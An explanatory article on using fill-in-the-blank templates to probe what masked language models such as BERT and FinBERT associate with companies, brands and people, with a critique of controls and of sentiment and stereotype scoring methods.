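# Fill-in-the-blank tests of what masked language models associate with named companies, brands and people

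## How a masked language model fills a blank

A masked language model is a neural network that learns to predict hidden words from the text on both sides of them. The best-known one is BERT, which researchers at Google released in 2018. Given the sentence "Nokia is a [MASK] company", where [MASK] is a special token that marks the blank, BERT returns a probability for every word in its vocabulary. To use this as a test, researchers write a short sentence with a slot for a name, insert a company, brand or person, and take the most probable words for the blank as a sign of what the model associates with that name. The fixed sentence is called a cloze template, the named thing is an entity, and a word the model predicts for the blank, with its probability, is a completion.

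Masked models are much smaller than today's chatbots and cannot hold a conversation, but plenty of software still runs on them, mainly because of cost. *ModernELECTRA* (Shtopko, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) calls bidirectional encoders, the family that includes BERT, "the workhorse of production NLP" and lists classifying text, recognizing names and searching documents among their uses. *UltraBERT* (Park, Lee and Kang, 2026) adds filtering training data for larger models and scoring those models' outputs during reinforcement learning. Finance has its own versions, including FinBERT, which *Evaluating Financial Sentiment in the Age of AI* (Bisharat and Hean, 2026) describes as a widely used tool for measuring the tone of financial text.

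### Tokens and training

Before the model sees any text, a program called a tokeniser cuts it into tokens: whole words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed list, the vocabulary. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, used a vocabulary of 30,000 entries. Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019), in *RoBERTa*, a retraining of BERT on more text, went up to 50,000. Common words have an entry of their own and rarer ones come in pieces, so that BERT handles "flightless" as "flight" plus "less". One blank takes one entry. A word without an entry of its own can therefore never appear as a completion, however apt it would be. (Names can split into several tokens too, which causes separate trouble.)

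Training hides some of the tokens in ordinary text. BERT's procedure picks 15% of the token positions at random. It replaces 80% of the tokens in those positions with [MASK] and 10% with a random token, and leaves the other 10% unchanged. Devlin and colleagues illustrate this with "my dog is hairy". If the procedure picks the fourth word, the model usually gets "my dog is [MASK]", and occasionally gets "my dog is apple" or the original sentence. In every case it has to predict "hairy". The penalty for each prediction is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the original token, and training adjusts the model's parameters over a million steps to reduce that penalty.

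The target is the word the writer used, and the penalty does not depend on whether that word is true or fair. The model does best when its probabilities match how often writers use each word in that kind of context, which is why we would expect its completions to carry praise, blame or prejudice.

A fill-in-the-blank test repeats the training exercise almost exactly, but with much less context. BERT trained on sequences of 128 tokens for 90% of its steps and on sequences of 512 for the rest, and Liu and colleagues trained RoBERTa on full-length sequences only. "Nokia is a [MASK] company" has about half a dozen tokens, so the model has only the name and three or four other words from which to predict the missing one.

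The 15% masking rate is a convention, and Shtopko and colleagues put the range for masked models at 15 to 30%. Park and colleagues, who trained encoders on up to 8.8 trillion tokens, found that lower rates help classification and higher rates help document search. Their model, UltraBERT, trains on a mixture of texts masked at 5% and at 50%, with a separate output layer for each rate, so the same blank could in principle get two different rankings. Some encoders cannot be tested this way. DeBERTaV3, a popular choice for classification, learns to detect which tokens in a text a smaller model has replaced. It is trained to give a yes or no for each token, so it does not rank words that could fill a blank.

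### One sentence from input to ranked completions

Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, gave the larger version of BERT the sentence "iPod Touch is produced by [MASK]". The tokeniser splits the sentence into tokens and adds a marker at each end. Each token then becomes a vector, a list of 1,024 numbers that represents the token and its position. Each of the model's 24 layers updates the vector at every position with information from all the other positions, left and right. By the end, the vector at the blank depends on the entire sentence, including "iPod Touch".

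An output layer turns that last vector into one raw score for each vocabulary entry. The scores can be any numbers, positive or negative. A function called the softmax converts them into probabilities:

p(w) = exp(z_w) / Σ_v exp(z_v)

Here z_w is the score of word w, and the sum in the denominator runs over every entry v in the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of three words and scores of 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The probabilities sum to one, so a word can only gain probability if other words lose it. They depend only on the differences between scores, and raising a word's score by one point multiplies its odds against another word by 2.72. This is why most scoring methods work with logarithms of probabilities.

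The table below shows the top of the ranking for the iPod sentence. Petroni and colleagues report the log-probabilities, and the last column gives the corresponding probabilities, assuming natural logarithms.

| Completion | Log-probability | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apple | −1.6 | 0.20 |
| Nokia | −1.7 | 0.18 |
| Sony | −2.0 | 0.14 |
| Samsung | −2.6 | 0.07 |
| Intel | −3.1 | 0.05 |

The first completion is correct, but it is only about 1.1 times as probable as Nokia, and more than a third of the probability lies outside the top five. Neither fact is visible in a ranking without probabilities. For "JDK is developed by [MASK]" (JDK is a toolkit for Java programmers), the same model gave IBM, Intel, Microsoft, HP and Nokia, but not the right answer, Oracle. Still, all five are technology companies, and Petroni and colleagues found that BERT generally tends to predict the right type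 of thing even when its specific answer is wrong. A good part of any list of completions therefore comes from the frame of the sentence, and a tester who wants to learn about the name has to separate its effect from that of the frame.

### From reading tests to questions without a right answer

In 1953 Wilson Taylor proposed the cloze procedure as a way to measure how readable a passage is. Words are deleted at random and people try to fill the blanks. The more they fill correctly, the more readable the passage is rated. Matuschak, in notes on Taylor's "Cloze Procedure", stresses that the deletions are random and that later users of the term have often dropped this condition. Devlin and colleagues cite Taylor's task as the inspiration for BERT's training, which also hides words at random. In a test of company names, the researcher chooses which word to hide, which makes the test more like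 an ordinary sentence-completion exam, a format Taylor distinguished from his procedure. The test also measures the model that fills the blanks, rather than the readability of the text.

Petroni and colleagues used fill-in-the-blank sentences to test factual knowledge. They took facts from sources such as Wikidata, wrote one template for each relation ("[name] was born in [MASK]"), and counted a model as knowing that Dante was born in Florence if it could predict "Florence" in the blank. Across 41 Wikidata relations, the larger BERT's first choice was right 32.3% of the time, compared with 22.0% for a baseline that ignored the name and proposed the most frequent answers for each relation in the test data. On one-to-one relations such as "capital of", BERT scored 74.5%. Petroni and colleagues concede that BERT may get its correct answers from patterns of words that occur together, without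 any real understanding.

They also conceded that other templates would give better or worse results for some relations. They argued that a fixed template gives a lower bound on the facts a model holds, because if one wording draws out the right answer, the model has the fact, and a better wording could only reveal more. This led to research on methods that mine, rewrite or optimise prompts until a model yields more correct answers, which Youssef, Koraş and colleagues (2023) survey in *Give Me the Facts!*.

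All of this depends on having an answer key, and "Nokia is a [MASK] company" has none, at least when the researcher is studying evaluations. If one wording produces "great" and another produces "terrible", neither result is a lower bound on anything, and researchers can't choose the more accurate template because accuracy is undefined. Evaluative probing uses the same format as factual probing, but researchers can't justify a single template in the same way. They need another justification for the wording, such as agreement between many templates or a match with what people think of the company.

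### Facts, evaluations and stereotypes

Suppose the model completes the Nokia sentence with "Finnish", "great" and "reserved" (all invented examples). "Finnish" states a fact that anyone can check. "Great" is an evaluation, and two well-informed people could disagree about it. "Reserved" would be a stereotype if the model predicts it because writers describe Finns in general that way and Nokia is Finnish. A stereotype here means a generalisation about a category, applied to a member regardless of what that member is like.

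The predicted word alone often doesn't show what kind of association it expresses. "Cheap" can describe a low price or criticize poor quality. "Greedy", after the name of a bank, may reflect what journalists wrote about that bank or what people say about banks in general. If the model predicts "greedy" for every bank, the association is probably with banking or the template rather than the name. Completions like "holding" or "limited" are common before the word "company" and express no attitude.

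Most methods for scoring such completions come from studies of social groups, such as women, immigrants or members of a religion. These studies have a natural standard of fairness. If a model links "he" to competence more strongly than "she" in otherwise identical sentences, most people would call that a bias. No such standard requires two companies to get equal scores. One of them may have defrauded its customers, in which case a model's association between that company and fraud is accurate. A gap between two entities can therefore reflect their record, their press coverage, a stereotype about their country or industry, or an accident of how the tokeniser splits the name, and the score alone is not enough to tell which.

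### The models and their training texts

A masked model reproduces the habits of the writers in its training text, so it matters a good deal who those writers were. Four models come up repeatedly, and two of them are named FinBERT. Araci (2019) made one by further training the finished BERT on financial news. Yang, Uy and Huang (2020) built the other as a separate model from company filings, transcripts of investor calls, and analysts' reports.

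| Model | Training text | Vocabulary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BERT (Devlin and colleagues) | Books (800 million words) and English Wikipedia (2.5 billion words), 16 GB together | 30,000 |
| RoBERTa (Liu and colleagues) | BERT's text, plus 63 million news articles (76 GB), web pages shared on Reddit (38 GB) and story-like web text (31 GB) | 50,000 |
| FinBERT (Araci) | BERT's text, then 46,143 Reuters documents from 2008 to 2010 (29 million words) | BERT's |
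| FinBERT (Yang and colleagues) | Annual and quarterly reports (2.5 billion tokens), earnings calls (1.3 billion) and analyst reports (1.1 billion); two of its four versions start from BERT | BERT's, or its own of 28,573 or 30,873 |

BERT learned about companies mainly from Wikipedia, which aims for a neutral tone, so it will probably fill a blank about a firm with a fact more often than a judgment. News makes up nearly half of RoBERTa's training text by size. That news ends in February 2019, so the original model doesn't reflect later changes in a company's reputation.

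The Reuters articles used to train Araci's model date from the years of the financial crisis, which could plausibly affect what it associates with banks. It is less clear how much they changed the model. They contain less than 1% as many words as BERT's original training text, and in Araci's own test the further training raised accuracy on a sentiment task only from 85% to 86%. Yang and colleagues' model differs more from BERT. Two of its four versions were trained from scratch with a financial vocabulary that shares just 41% of its entries with BERT's. Their training text includes no novels or encyclopaedia articles, and much of it is companies' descriptions of themselves.

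If a study reports a result for "FinBERT" without naming the model's authors, readers can't tell which model was tested. Bisharat and Hean test "FinBERT" and "FinBERT-Tone" as separate models, and on a standard set of financial news sentences the first classifies 97.2% correctly and the second 91.7%. Araci's model has an advantage in this comparison because it was fine-tuned (trained further for a particular task) on sentences from the same collection. The version matters as much as the author. Araci's finished sentiment model has an output layer with three labels, positive, negative and neutral, where BERT has one score per vocabulary entry. It can judge the tone of a complete sentence about a company, but a researcher needs the version from before fine-tuning to fill a blank.

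## Reading out the most likely words for a name

The simplest way to use a blank is an open readout, in which the tester lists the words the model ranks highest instead of choosing candidate words in advance. Son, Lee and colleagues (2023) did this for Tesla and Ford in *Removing Non-Stationary Knowledge From Pre-Trained Language Models for Entity-Level Sentiment Classification*. The test takes up about a page and is the opening step of a longer study of how classifiers handle financial text, but it includes every step of the method and shows most of what can go wrong with it.

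### Ten words each for Tesla and Ford

Facts about companies change, while a model stops learning on the day its training ends, so Son and colleagues expected models to hold outdated information. They chose BERT and FinBERT because the two learned from text of different periods, and went through these steps:

1. They wrote one template, "C is a [MASK] company", where C stands for the name.
2. They replaced C with "Tesla" and ran the sentence through BERT.
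3. They sorted the vocabulary by probability and kept the top ten words.
4. They did the same with FinBERT, and then with "Ford" in both models, which made four lists.
5. They read the lists and sorted the words into classes.

Studies commonly keep only the ten most likely words. *Evaluating Language Models for Knowledge Base Completion* (2023), which queries BERT for facts, also keeps ten words out of about 29,000. With this cut-off, if "great" ranks tenth for Tesla and eleventh for Ford, it appears only in Tesla's list, even when its probabilities for the two names are nearly equal.

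The lists from BERT and FinBERT had only a few words in common. Son and colleagues found four kinds of completion in them:

| Class | Examples | How Son and colleagues read it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | "technology", "motor" | The word describes the company well |
| Wrong | "chinese", "british", "canadian", "gold" | The word does not fit the facts |
| Sentiment-bearing | "great" for Tesla and "dangerous" for Ford, both from FinBERT | The model prefers one company to another |
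| Once correct | "private" for Tesla, from both models | The word was true earlier and no longer is |

They call both the sentiment-bearing words and the once-correct words "non-stationary knowledge", because in both cases the model carries past associations into the present. They argue that a company's good reputation in old text does not predict its future returns.

As a demonstration that such words turn up at all, this is fine. It can't support much more than that. There are two companies and one template, and no statistics of any kind. FinBERT may complete the sentence with "dangerous" for every carmaker, or for every company with a short name, and two names are not enough to find out. The comparison between the models has a similar problem. BERT and FinBERT differ in the period of their training text but also in its genre, so a difference between their lists doesn't have to come from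 the dates. (Of the two FinBERTs, the paper cites Araci's.)

The sorting into classes is also less certain than it looks in the table. "Motor" counts as correct, but Ford's full name is Ford Motor Company, so the model may just be completing the name. "British" and "Canadian" count as wrong, but they are common words between "is a" and "company", particularly for a model trained on Wikipedia, where company articles often open with a nationality.

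*ALL Dolphins Are Intelligent and SOME Are Friendly* (Apidianaki and Garí Soler, 2021) provides some evidence on how well people agree about such judgments. It reports a much larger open readout on common nouns, which gave BERT sentences like "most balloons are [MASK]" and checked whether its top completions included properties that people had listed for the same noun. Two linguistics postgraduates also marked the top ten completions for 90 nouns as correct or wrong. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was only fair, at 0.39 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Sorting completions for companies into four classes, one of which requires knowing what used to be true, would probably be harder than choosing between two classes for things like balloons and mittens.

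### Is "private" outdated knowledge?

Son and colleagues' most original claim is that models complete the sentence with outdated facts. Their only example is the word "private" for Tesla. The company has been publicly traded since 2010, so they conclude that both models contain outdated information about it.

The dates don't fit this explanation very well for BERT. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) puts BERT's knowledge cutoff at October 2018, eight years after the listing, so most of the Wikipedia text about Tesla in BERT's training data must have described a listed company. A simpler explanation is that "private company" is a common phrase, and the model would predict "private" for almost any name in that position. "Private" can also mean not owned by the government, and in that sense Tesla is still a private company and the completion belongs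 in the "correct" class.

FinBERT is harder to judge. Much of the Reuters news that Araci used predates the listing, but BERT also gives "private", so Araci's model could have inherited the word from it. If the model was instead the FinBERT of Yang and colleagues, its training data included company filings and earnings calls up to 2019 but analyst reports only up to 2008.

Outdated completions may still exist. He and colleagues gave BERT a sentence about who took office as US president after the election of a given year, with the name blanked out. BERT filled the blank correctly for 1992 and 2008, but wrongly gave Clinton for 2000 and Obama for 2016. This looks like the kind of error Son and colleagues meant, but both wrong answers name the president who was in office during the election. BERT may therefore be producing the name that appears most often near that year rather than an outdated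 fact.

ChronoBERT, also built by He and colleagues, could settle the question about Tesla more directly. It is a series of 26 masked language models, one for each year from 1999 to 2024, each trained only on text available by the end of its year. A tester could run "Tesla is a [MASK] company" through the whole series. If "private" reflects a fact about Tesla, its probability should be higher in the models from just before 2010 and fall in the years after. If "private company" is just a common phrase, the probability should not shift around 2010.

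No model in the series filled the blank in the presidential sentence with a first-term president elected after its cutoff, which shows that the models' training data is separated by date. For the 2024 election, the models with cutoffs from 1999 to 2019 predicted Clinton, Obama, Wilson, Monroe or Washington. These predictions can't reflect knowledge of 2024, and the models produced presidents' names because the sentence calls for one.

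In ChronoBERT, He and colleagues made each year's model by continuing to train the previous year's, and the first had gone through its pre-2000 text more than 70 times. Old text therefore still has a lot of influence on the later models, so "private" might fade slowly even if it did start as a fact. Gebhart and Funk (2026) avoid this problem in *SciTBERT* by training a separate model from scratch for each year, with its own vocabulary. But their series begins in 2013, after Tesla's listing, and its training text consists of scientific papers, patents and educational web pages. The series would suit a company whose situation has changed since then, if enough of that kind of text mentions the company.

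### The same sentence with an invented name

An easier test needs no new models. The tester runs the same template with a name that means nothing to the model, such as the made-up "Torvelin", and compares the probabilities. Suppose BERT gives "private" a probability of 0.06 after "Tesla" (these numbers are invented). If it also gives 0.06 after "Torvelin", the name "Tesla" contributed nothing, and the word comes from "is a [MASK] company". If it gives 0.01 after "Torvelin", then "Tesla" made "private" six times as probable.

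The two explanations of "private" predict different results:

| If "private" comes from | Invented names | Carmakers listed for decades | Tesla in yearly models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The common phrase "private company" | About as probable as for Tesla | About as probable as for Tesla | No fall after 2010 |
| An outdated fact about Tesla | Much less probable | Much less probable | Fall after 2010 |

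The invented name is not enough of a control on its own, because the model might link "private" with young technology firms in general. "Private" would then score higher for Tesla than for "Torvelin" even if the model had no outdated fact about Tesla. Adding other technology firms that went public long ago would reveal this. "Great" and "dangerous" need controls too. Until someone reports how often FinBERT predicts "dangerous" for an invented company, we don't know whether the word has anything to do with Ford.

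Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021) ran a similar control for factual questions in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*. They blanked out the name along with the answer, so that "Steve Jobs was born in [MASK]" became "[MASK] was born in [MASK]". BERT's answers to that sentence can only come from the frame. They then compared how often each answer came up with and without names. The correlation was above 0.6 in more than half of the relations they tested. They call this "guided guessing", in which the frame supplies a set of usual answers and the name shifts the choice among them somewhat.

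They also built a second set of test questions with the same 41 relations as Petroni and colleagues' benchmark, but with every answer equally common. The five most frequent correct answers to each relation covered about 8% of the new questions, but BERT's five most frequent predictions still covered 52%. BERT's first choice was right for 16% of the new questions, compared with 30% of the old ones, which suggests that a good part of its earlier success came from guessing common answers, which were often right on the old test.

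In one of their examples, which tested where people worked, the template "x used to work in y" got 11% of the answers right, while "x was born in y" got 40%. The second template is about birthplace, but the places the model tends to fill in happen to match the answers in the test.

The frame may matter just as much when the blank calls for a judgment. In a test of a company's reputation it may well matter more, since the company's name may appear only a few times in the model's training data, while "is a great company" appears very often.

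### Choosing a neutral name

A control is only as good as the name in it, and there are several ways to get one.

Blanking out the name, as Cao and colleagues did, avoids having to choose a replacement. But it hides a second token in a very short sentence, and the model may behave differently when a much larger share of the text is missing than in training. Another option is to leave the name out altogether. *Evaluating Company-specific Biases in Financial Sentiment Analysis using Large Language Models* (2024) compares a system's output for a text with and without the company name, on the grounds that a company has no natural opposite to swap in, the way "she" can replace "he". This works for a news story but not for "Tesla is a [MASK] company", which is no longer a sentence without "Tesla".

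Researchers now routinely use invented names to test larger models. *The Popular Get More Popular* (2026), an audit of how AI search ranks products, probably has the most careful design. Models rank web pages that are identical except for the names. One version of a page keeps its original brand, others use a better-known or lesser-known real brand, and one uses an invented brand. The invented names share no distinctive part with real ones, and their web domains don't exist. The audit also checks whether the models can still recognise the original brand from the rest of the page after all names have been replaced.

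Most of this also applies to a cloze template. Using real names at different levels of fame along with invented ones would separate the effect of being a known company from the effect of being Tesla. The recognition check matters less, because a template of four or five words contains nothing that could identify the company.

A neutral name for a cloze template should sound like a company and otherwise suggest as little as possible. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026), a study of brand bias in product recommendations, used a language model to propose 30 candidate names for each type of skincare product and kept nine per type after validation. They include "PureGlow Essence" and "HydraSync Therapy". That study needed convincing names for skin creams, but these would be a poor choice for a fill-in-the-blank test. A tokeniser would probably break "PureGlow" into pieces such as "pure" and "glow", and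 the model could then base its predictions on those two flattering words.

Models can also produce negative text about real names that seem neutral. Shwartz, Rudinger and Tafjord (2020), in *You are grounded!*, gave several models the opening "[NAME] is a" with common American first names and the first names of people in the news. They generated 50 continuations for each name and scored how negative these were. The models predict the next word rather than a masked one, but the design is the same. With the largest version of GPT-2, the average negativity was 0.33, with a standard deviation of 0.08 between names. "Donald" scored 0.55, nearly three standard deviations above average, presumably because of Donald Trump. "Alice", which has no such obvious association, scored even higher, at 0.62.

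A tester who had picked Alice as the neutral comparison for Donald would have concluded that the model associates Donald with fairly positive words. The result for Donald can only be interpreted by comparing it with the spread across many names, and the same is true for companies. Testing a few dozen invented company names would give an average and a spread for "great" or "private", and the tester could then check whether Tesla falls outside that spread. This takes very little work, because each name needs only one more run of a small model on a very short sentence.

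### A larger study of brands

*What BERTs and GPTs know about your brand?* (Srivastava, Pilli and colleagues, 2021) covers 697 major US brands in 16 product categories and 40 attribute words, such as "innovative" and "fun". The brands and attributes come from earlier research on how consumers see brands. The study tested five models: BERT; RoBERTa; DistilBERT and ALBERT, which are slimmed-down relatives of BERT; and BART, which was trained to restore damaged text.

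All 40 attributes are positive. The consumer research contained only two negative ones, "arrogant" and "unapproachable", and the study left them out. The study can therefore find that a model links Disney with "magical", but not that it links Ford with a word like "dangerous". Srivastava and colleagues acknowledged this and planned to add negative words later.

Srivastava and colleagues used real sentences in their cloze test instead of a fixed template. Some come from a collection in which people state an advertisement's message, such as "I should buy Converse shoes because they are stylish". Others come from web pages that mention a brand and an attribute, such as "Verizon is a global leader delivering innovative communications solutions". They hid the attribute word and counted the association as captured if that word was among the model's top five completions.

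They then repeated the test with nonsense words in the sentences, to see how much the result depended on context. For example, "I should play Nintendo because it is [MASK]" became "I snap play Nintendo ya it is [MASK]". The table shows the share of sentences in which the original word was in the top five.

| Model | Advertisements | Advertisements with nonsense words | Web pages | Web pages with nonsense words |
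| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| RoBERTa | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| DistilBERT | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| ALBERT | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| BART | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.61 |

These scores are high, given that the models choose from a vocabulary of tens of thousands of words. But a model can do well just by being good at restoring text, because the correct answer, as in training, is the word that somebody wrote in that sentence. The blank in "Delivering [MASK] communications solutions", for example, is not hard to fill, whichever company the sentence describes.

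Swapping in nonsense words can't show what the brand contributes, because the brand stays in the sentence. In the published example, "play" stays alongside "Nintendo", and most things that people play are fun. A small drop could mean that the model relies on the brand and hardly needs the other words, or that "play" and "it is" were enough without the brand. Srivastava and colleagues conclude only that context has a moderate influence on the attribute words, which is reasonable but leaves open whether the brand has any influence.

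The method comes from *oLMpics* (Talmor, Elazar and colleagues, 2019), which tested whether models use the language of a question when they compare two ages. One control replaced key words such as "than" and "age" with nonsense and kept the two numbers. A second removed everything except the numbers and the blank, leaving "24 [MASK] 55". Keeping the numbers was right there, because the test was about the words around them. The brand study is about the name, so its control needs to keep the surrounding words and change the name.

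The drops are also much smaller in the brand study than in Talmor and colleagues' age comparisons. Their nonsense words lowered the accuracy of the larger RoBERTa, which compares ages almost perfectly, by an average of 31 percentage points over a series of fine-tuning runs, and removing the language lowered it by 51. In the brand study, the largest drop is 7 points, and two of the five models show no drop on web sentences. The most likely reason for the smaller drops is that words like "should" and "because" contributed little to the prediction.

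Srivastava and colleagues also fine-tuned four of the models on the advertisement sentences. BERT improved most, by about 22%, and ALBERT least, by about 8%. They take this as a sign that BERT's internal representations are well suited to tasks about brand personality. But the fine-tuning sentences share a format ("I should … because …"), so a model trained on them can learn which adjectives people often put at the end of such sentences without learning anything about a brand.

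A simple baseline would have helped here, such as one that ignores the brand name and always proposes the five attributes most common in the sentences. Apidianaki and Garí Soler used a comparable baseline for nouns. They compared BERT with a frequency count, which proposed the words that most often come directly before a noun in a large collection of text. With its best template, BERT included a correct property among its top ten completions for 56% of 509 nouns, but the frequency count did better than BERT with two of the other templates.

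An even better check would be to run every sentence again with the brand replaced, once by an invented name and once by a rival from the same category. If the model predicts "fun" as often for an invented console maker as for Nintendo, the word comes from the sentence. If it predicts "fun" for Nintendo and its rivals but not for the invented name, it has probably learned something about games companies. The association is with Nintendo itself only if "fun" appears more often for Nintendo than for its rivals. The Verizon sentence would most likely fail the comparison with an invented name, because almost any company might be said to deliver "innovative" solutions.

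## Turning the words into sentiment and stereotype scores

Testers can compare lists of completions more easily by giving each list a score. One method is to average the words' ratings from a lexicon, a list of words that people have rated from negative to positive. Testers can also run a sentiment classifier on the completed sentences, or count how many completions appear on a list of known stereotypes. The same completions can be rated favourable by one method and unfavourable by another.

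### Averaging the ratings of words

In *Gender Bias, Social Bias and Representation*, Khadilkar, KhudaBukhsh and Mitchell (2021) studied how films portray women and men. They trained BERT further on film subtitles from different periods and had each version fill the same blanks. They then took a plain average of the top completions' ratings on a scale from 1 to 10; most of these completions were occupations. For women, the average rose from 4.64 with Bollywood films of 1950–1969 to 5.7 with those of 2000–2020.

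Each average includes only about eleven words, so one word can change it a lot. The lexicon rates "woman" at 7.09 and "man" at 5.42, and both appear among the completions. Swapping one for the other changes the average by 0.15, half of the total rise for men in Bollywood films. Because of the gap between these two ratings, Khadilkar and colleagues compared scores only within the same gender.

A plain average also gives the eleventh word as much weight as the first, even if its probability is far lower. Weighting by probability fixes this:

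S_K(e) = Σ p(w | e) · s(w) / Σ p(w | e)

Here p(w | e) is the probability of word w in the blank after entity e, and s(w) is the word's rating, for example from −1 to +1. Both sums run over the K most probable completions, excluding any that aren't in the lexicon. *Smells like Teen Spirit* (2022), a study of sensory language in fiction, uses a closely related method. It takes RoBERTa's 100 most probable words for a blank, looks them up in a lexicon of the senses, and combines their probabilities into one score per sense.

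Suppose a model completes "X is a [MASK] company" as follows (all numbers are invented):

| Rank | Completion | Probability | Rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | private | 0.20 | 0 |
| 2 | holding | 0.10 | not in the lexicon |
| 3 | great | 0.08 | +0.8 |
| 4 | failed | 0.05 | −0.6 |
| 5 | greedy | 0.04 | −0.8 |
| 6 | corrupt | 0.03 | −0.9 |

With K = 6, the numerator is 0.064 − 0.030 − 0.032 − 0.027 = −0.025. The denominator is 0.40, the total probability of the five rated words, so the score is −0.06. The plain average of the same five ratings is much lower, at −0.30, because it ignores probability and three negative words outnumber "great", the most probable of the four.

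### How many words to keep, and what to do with neutral ones

The example gives quite different scores if the tester keeps three words instead of six, or treats "private" and "holding" differently:

| Treatment | K = 3 | K = 6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keep neutral words, drop unlisted ones | 0.23 | −0.06 |
| Drop both | 0.80 | −0.13 |
| Keep neutral words, count unlisted ones as neutral | 0.17 | −0.05 |

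None of these treatments is wrong. Dropping neutral words measures the tone of the model's evaluations, while keeping them also accounts for how often the model makes evaluations. A model like BERT will probably answer mostly with facts, so dropping neutral words could leave a score that depends on a few percent of the probability. A study that drops neutral words should report how much probability was left (0.20 in the example, with K = 6).

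Published studies also differ in how they treat words the lexicon doesn't list. *Classifying vaccine sentiment tweets by modelling domain-specific representation and commonsense knowledge* (2021) gives these words a zero, while other studies leave them out. Studies define "neutral" differently as well. VADER, a popular lexicon-based tool, rates a text from −1 to +1. *A Scalable and Automated Framework for Tracking the likely Adoption* (2024) counts scores between −0.05 and 0.05 as neutral, while *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the range from −0.5 to 0.5. A text that scores 0.3 is therefore positive in the 2024 study and neutral in the 2026 study.

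The number of words also matters with real models. Nozza, Bianchi and Hovy (2021), in *HONEST*, measured how often models complete sentences about women and men with a hurtful word. Their score is the share of the top K completions that appear in HurtLex, a lexicon of offensive words. These are the percentages for five English models:

| Model | K = 1 | K = 5 | K = 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT, smaller | 1.19 | 2.67 | 3.55 |
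| BERT, larger | 3.33 | 3.43 | 4.30 |
| RoBERTa, smaller | 2.38 | 5.38 | 5.74 |
| RoBERTa, larger | 2.62 | 2.33 | 3.05 |
| DistilBERT | 1.90 | 3.81 | 3.96 |

The larger RoBERTa has the second-highest score at K = 1 and the lowest at K = 5 and K = 20. The test has 420 sentences per language, so at K = 1 the smaller BERT's 1.19% comes from five sentences and the larger RoBERTa's 2.62% from eleven. With so few hits, a ranking based on the first completion isn't very reliable. A larger K gives steadier counts but includes unlikely words, and this score doesn't weight words by probability.

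Gaps in a lexicon can look like differences between groups. In *HONEST*, general insults make up 12.3% of completions for men and 9.2% for women. Nozza and colleagues attribute the difference to HurtLex, which lists many insults only in the masculine. Its Italian part, for example, has "buffone" (clown) but not the feminine "buffona". A company test could have the same problem if the lexicon includes the usual words for one industry but not those for another.

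### Running a classifier on the completed sentence

A classifier can detect a meaning that no single word carries, but its score may also depend on the name in the sentence. Hutchinson, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2020), in *Social Biases in NLP Models as Barriers for Persons with Disabilities*, found that a widely used toxicity classifier scored "I am a tall person" 0.03 and "I am a deaf person" 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1. A sentiment classifier's scores also changed when they inserted phrases about disability.

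They therefore removed the phrase before scoring. They had BERT fill the blank in sentences about people with and without disabilities and took its top ten words for each sentence. They then put each word into "A person is …" and ran the sentiment classifier on the result. For most of the disability phrases, the classifier rated a larger share of the words negative than it did for the sentences about people without disabilities. Its own bias about disability can't explain this difference, because it never saw the phrases. A tester could do the same for companies by scoring "The company is great" instead of "Tesla is a great company".

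Nozza, Bianchi and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Harmful Sentence Completion in Language Models for LGBTQIA+ Individuals*, left the identity term in and compared the two kinds of scorer on the same completions. Averaged over five models, the HurtLex lexicon flagged 7.09% of the first completions and a toxicity classifier flagged 12.84%. The classifier caught sentences such as "The demisexual was hired as a joke", in which no single word is offensive. But four of the 13 flagged "demisexual" sentences the researchers read were positive or neutral, so part of the higher figure probably comes from the identity terms. The two scorers also ranked the models differently. BERTweet, which was trained on tweets, had the highest score with the lexicon and tied for the lowest with the classifier.

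General sentiment tools disagree as well. *Generative Language Models Exhibit Social Identity Biases* (2023) reports results from three of them on the same 112,000 sentences:

| Tool | Positive | Negative |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RoBERTa classifier | 39.7% | 16.9% |
| VADER | 48.8% | 14.2% |
| LIWC, a word-counting tool | 43.5% | 9.5% |

Positive sentences outnumber negative ones by 2.3 to 1 with the classifier and by 4.6 to 1 with LIWC. A figure such as "40% positive completions" therefore means little without the name of the tool, and it can't be compared across studies that used different tools. *The Illinois Social Attitudes Aggregate Corpus (ISAAC)* (2026) runs three tools of different design on its texts and keeps their results in separate columns. In a company test, a gap between two names would be much more convincing if it appeared with all three tools than with only one.

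### Matching completions with known stereotypes

A sentiment score discards the content of an association, so "greedy" and "incompetent" might get the same rating even though they are different criticisms. In *Stepmothers are mean and academics are pretentious*, Choenni, Shutova and van Rooij (2021) kept the content by checking completions against stereotypes that people type into search engines.

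To collect these, they entered openings such as "Why are comedians so" into Google, Yahoo and DuckDuckGo and saved the suggested endings. They reasoned that people are more candid in a private search than in a survey. They used five wordings and 382 groups, then removed endings that were ungrammatical, neutral, tied to a passing trend or longer than one word. This left about 2,000 attributes for 274 groups, including "funny" and "depressed" for comedians and "rich" and "flaky" for Californians.

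The list has gaps where search engines filter their suggestions. Google turns off suggestions for groups that are frequent targets of hate, and none of the three engines produced stereotypes about LGBTQ+ people. A group may have few entries because the engines filter more of the suggestions about it.

Choenni and colleagues then gave the same questions to nine models with the attribute blanked out and kept the top 200 completions. They reordered these by how much more probable each word was when the group's name was shown than when it was masked. The score is recall at k, the share of a group's listed stereotypes that appear among the first k words. Most models did best on stereotypes about countries, and multilingual models did rather poorly on age, gender and political groups.

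Recall doesn't penalize a model for words that are not on the list, so a model that predicts "rich" for every group gets credit wherever "rich" is listed. The reordering reduces this problem at small values of k but makes no difference at k = 200, because all 200 words count in any order. Scoring each group's completions against the list for a different group would show how much of the recall comes from common adjectives.

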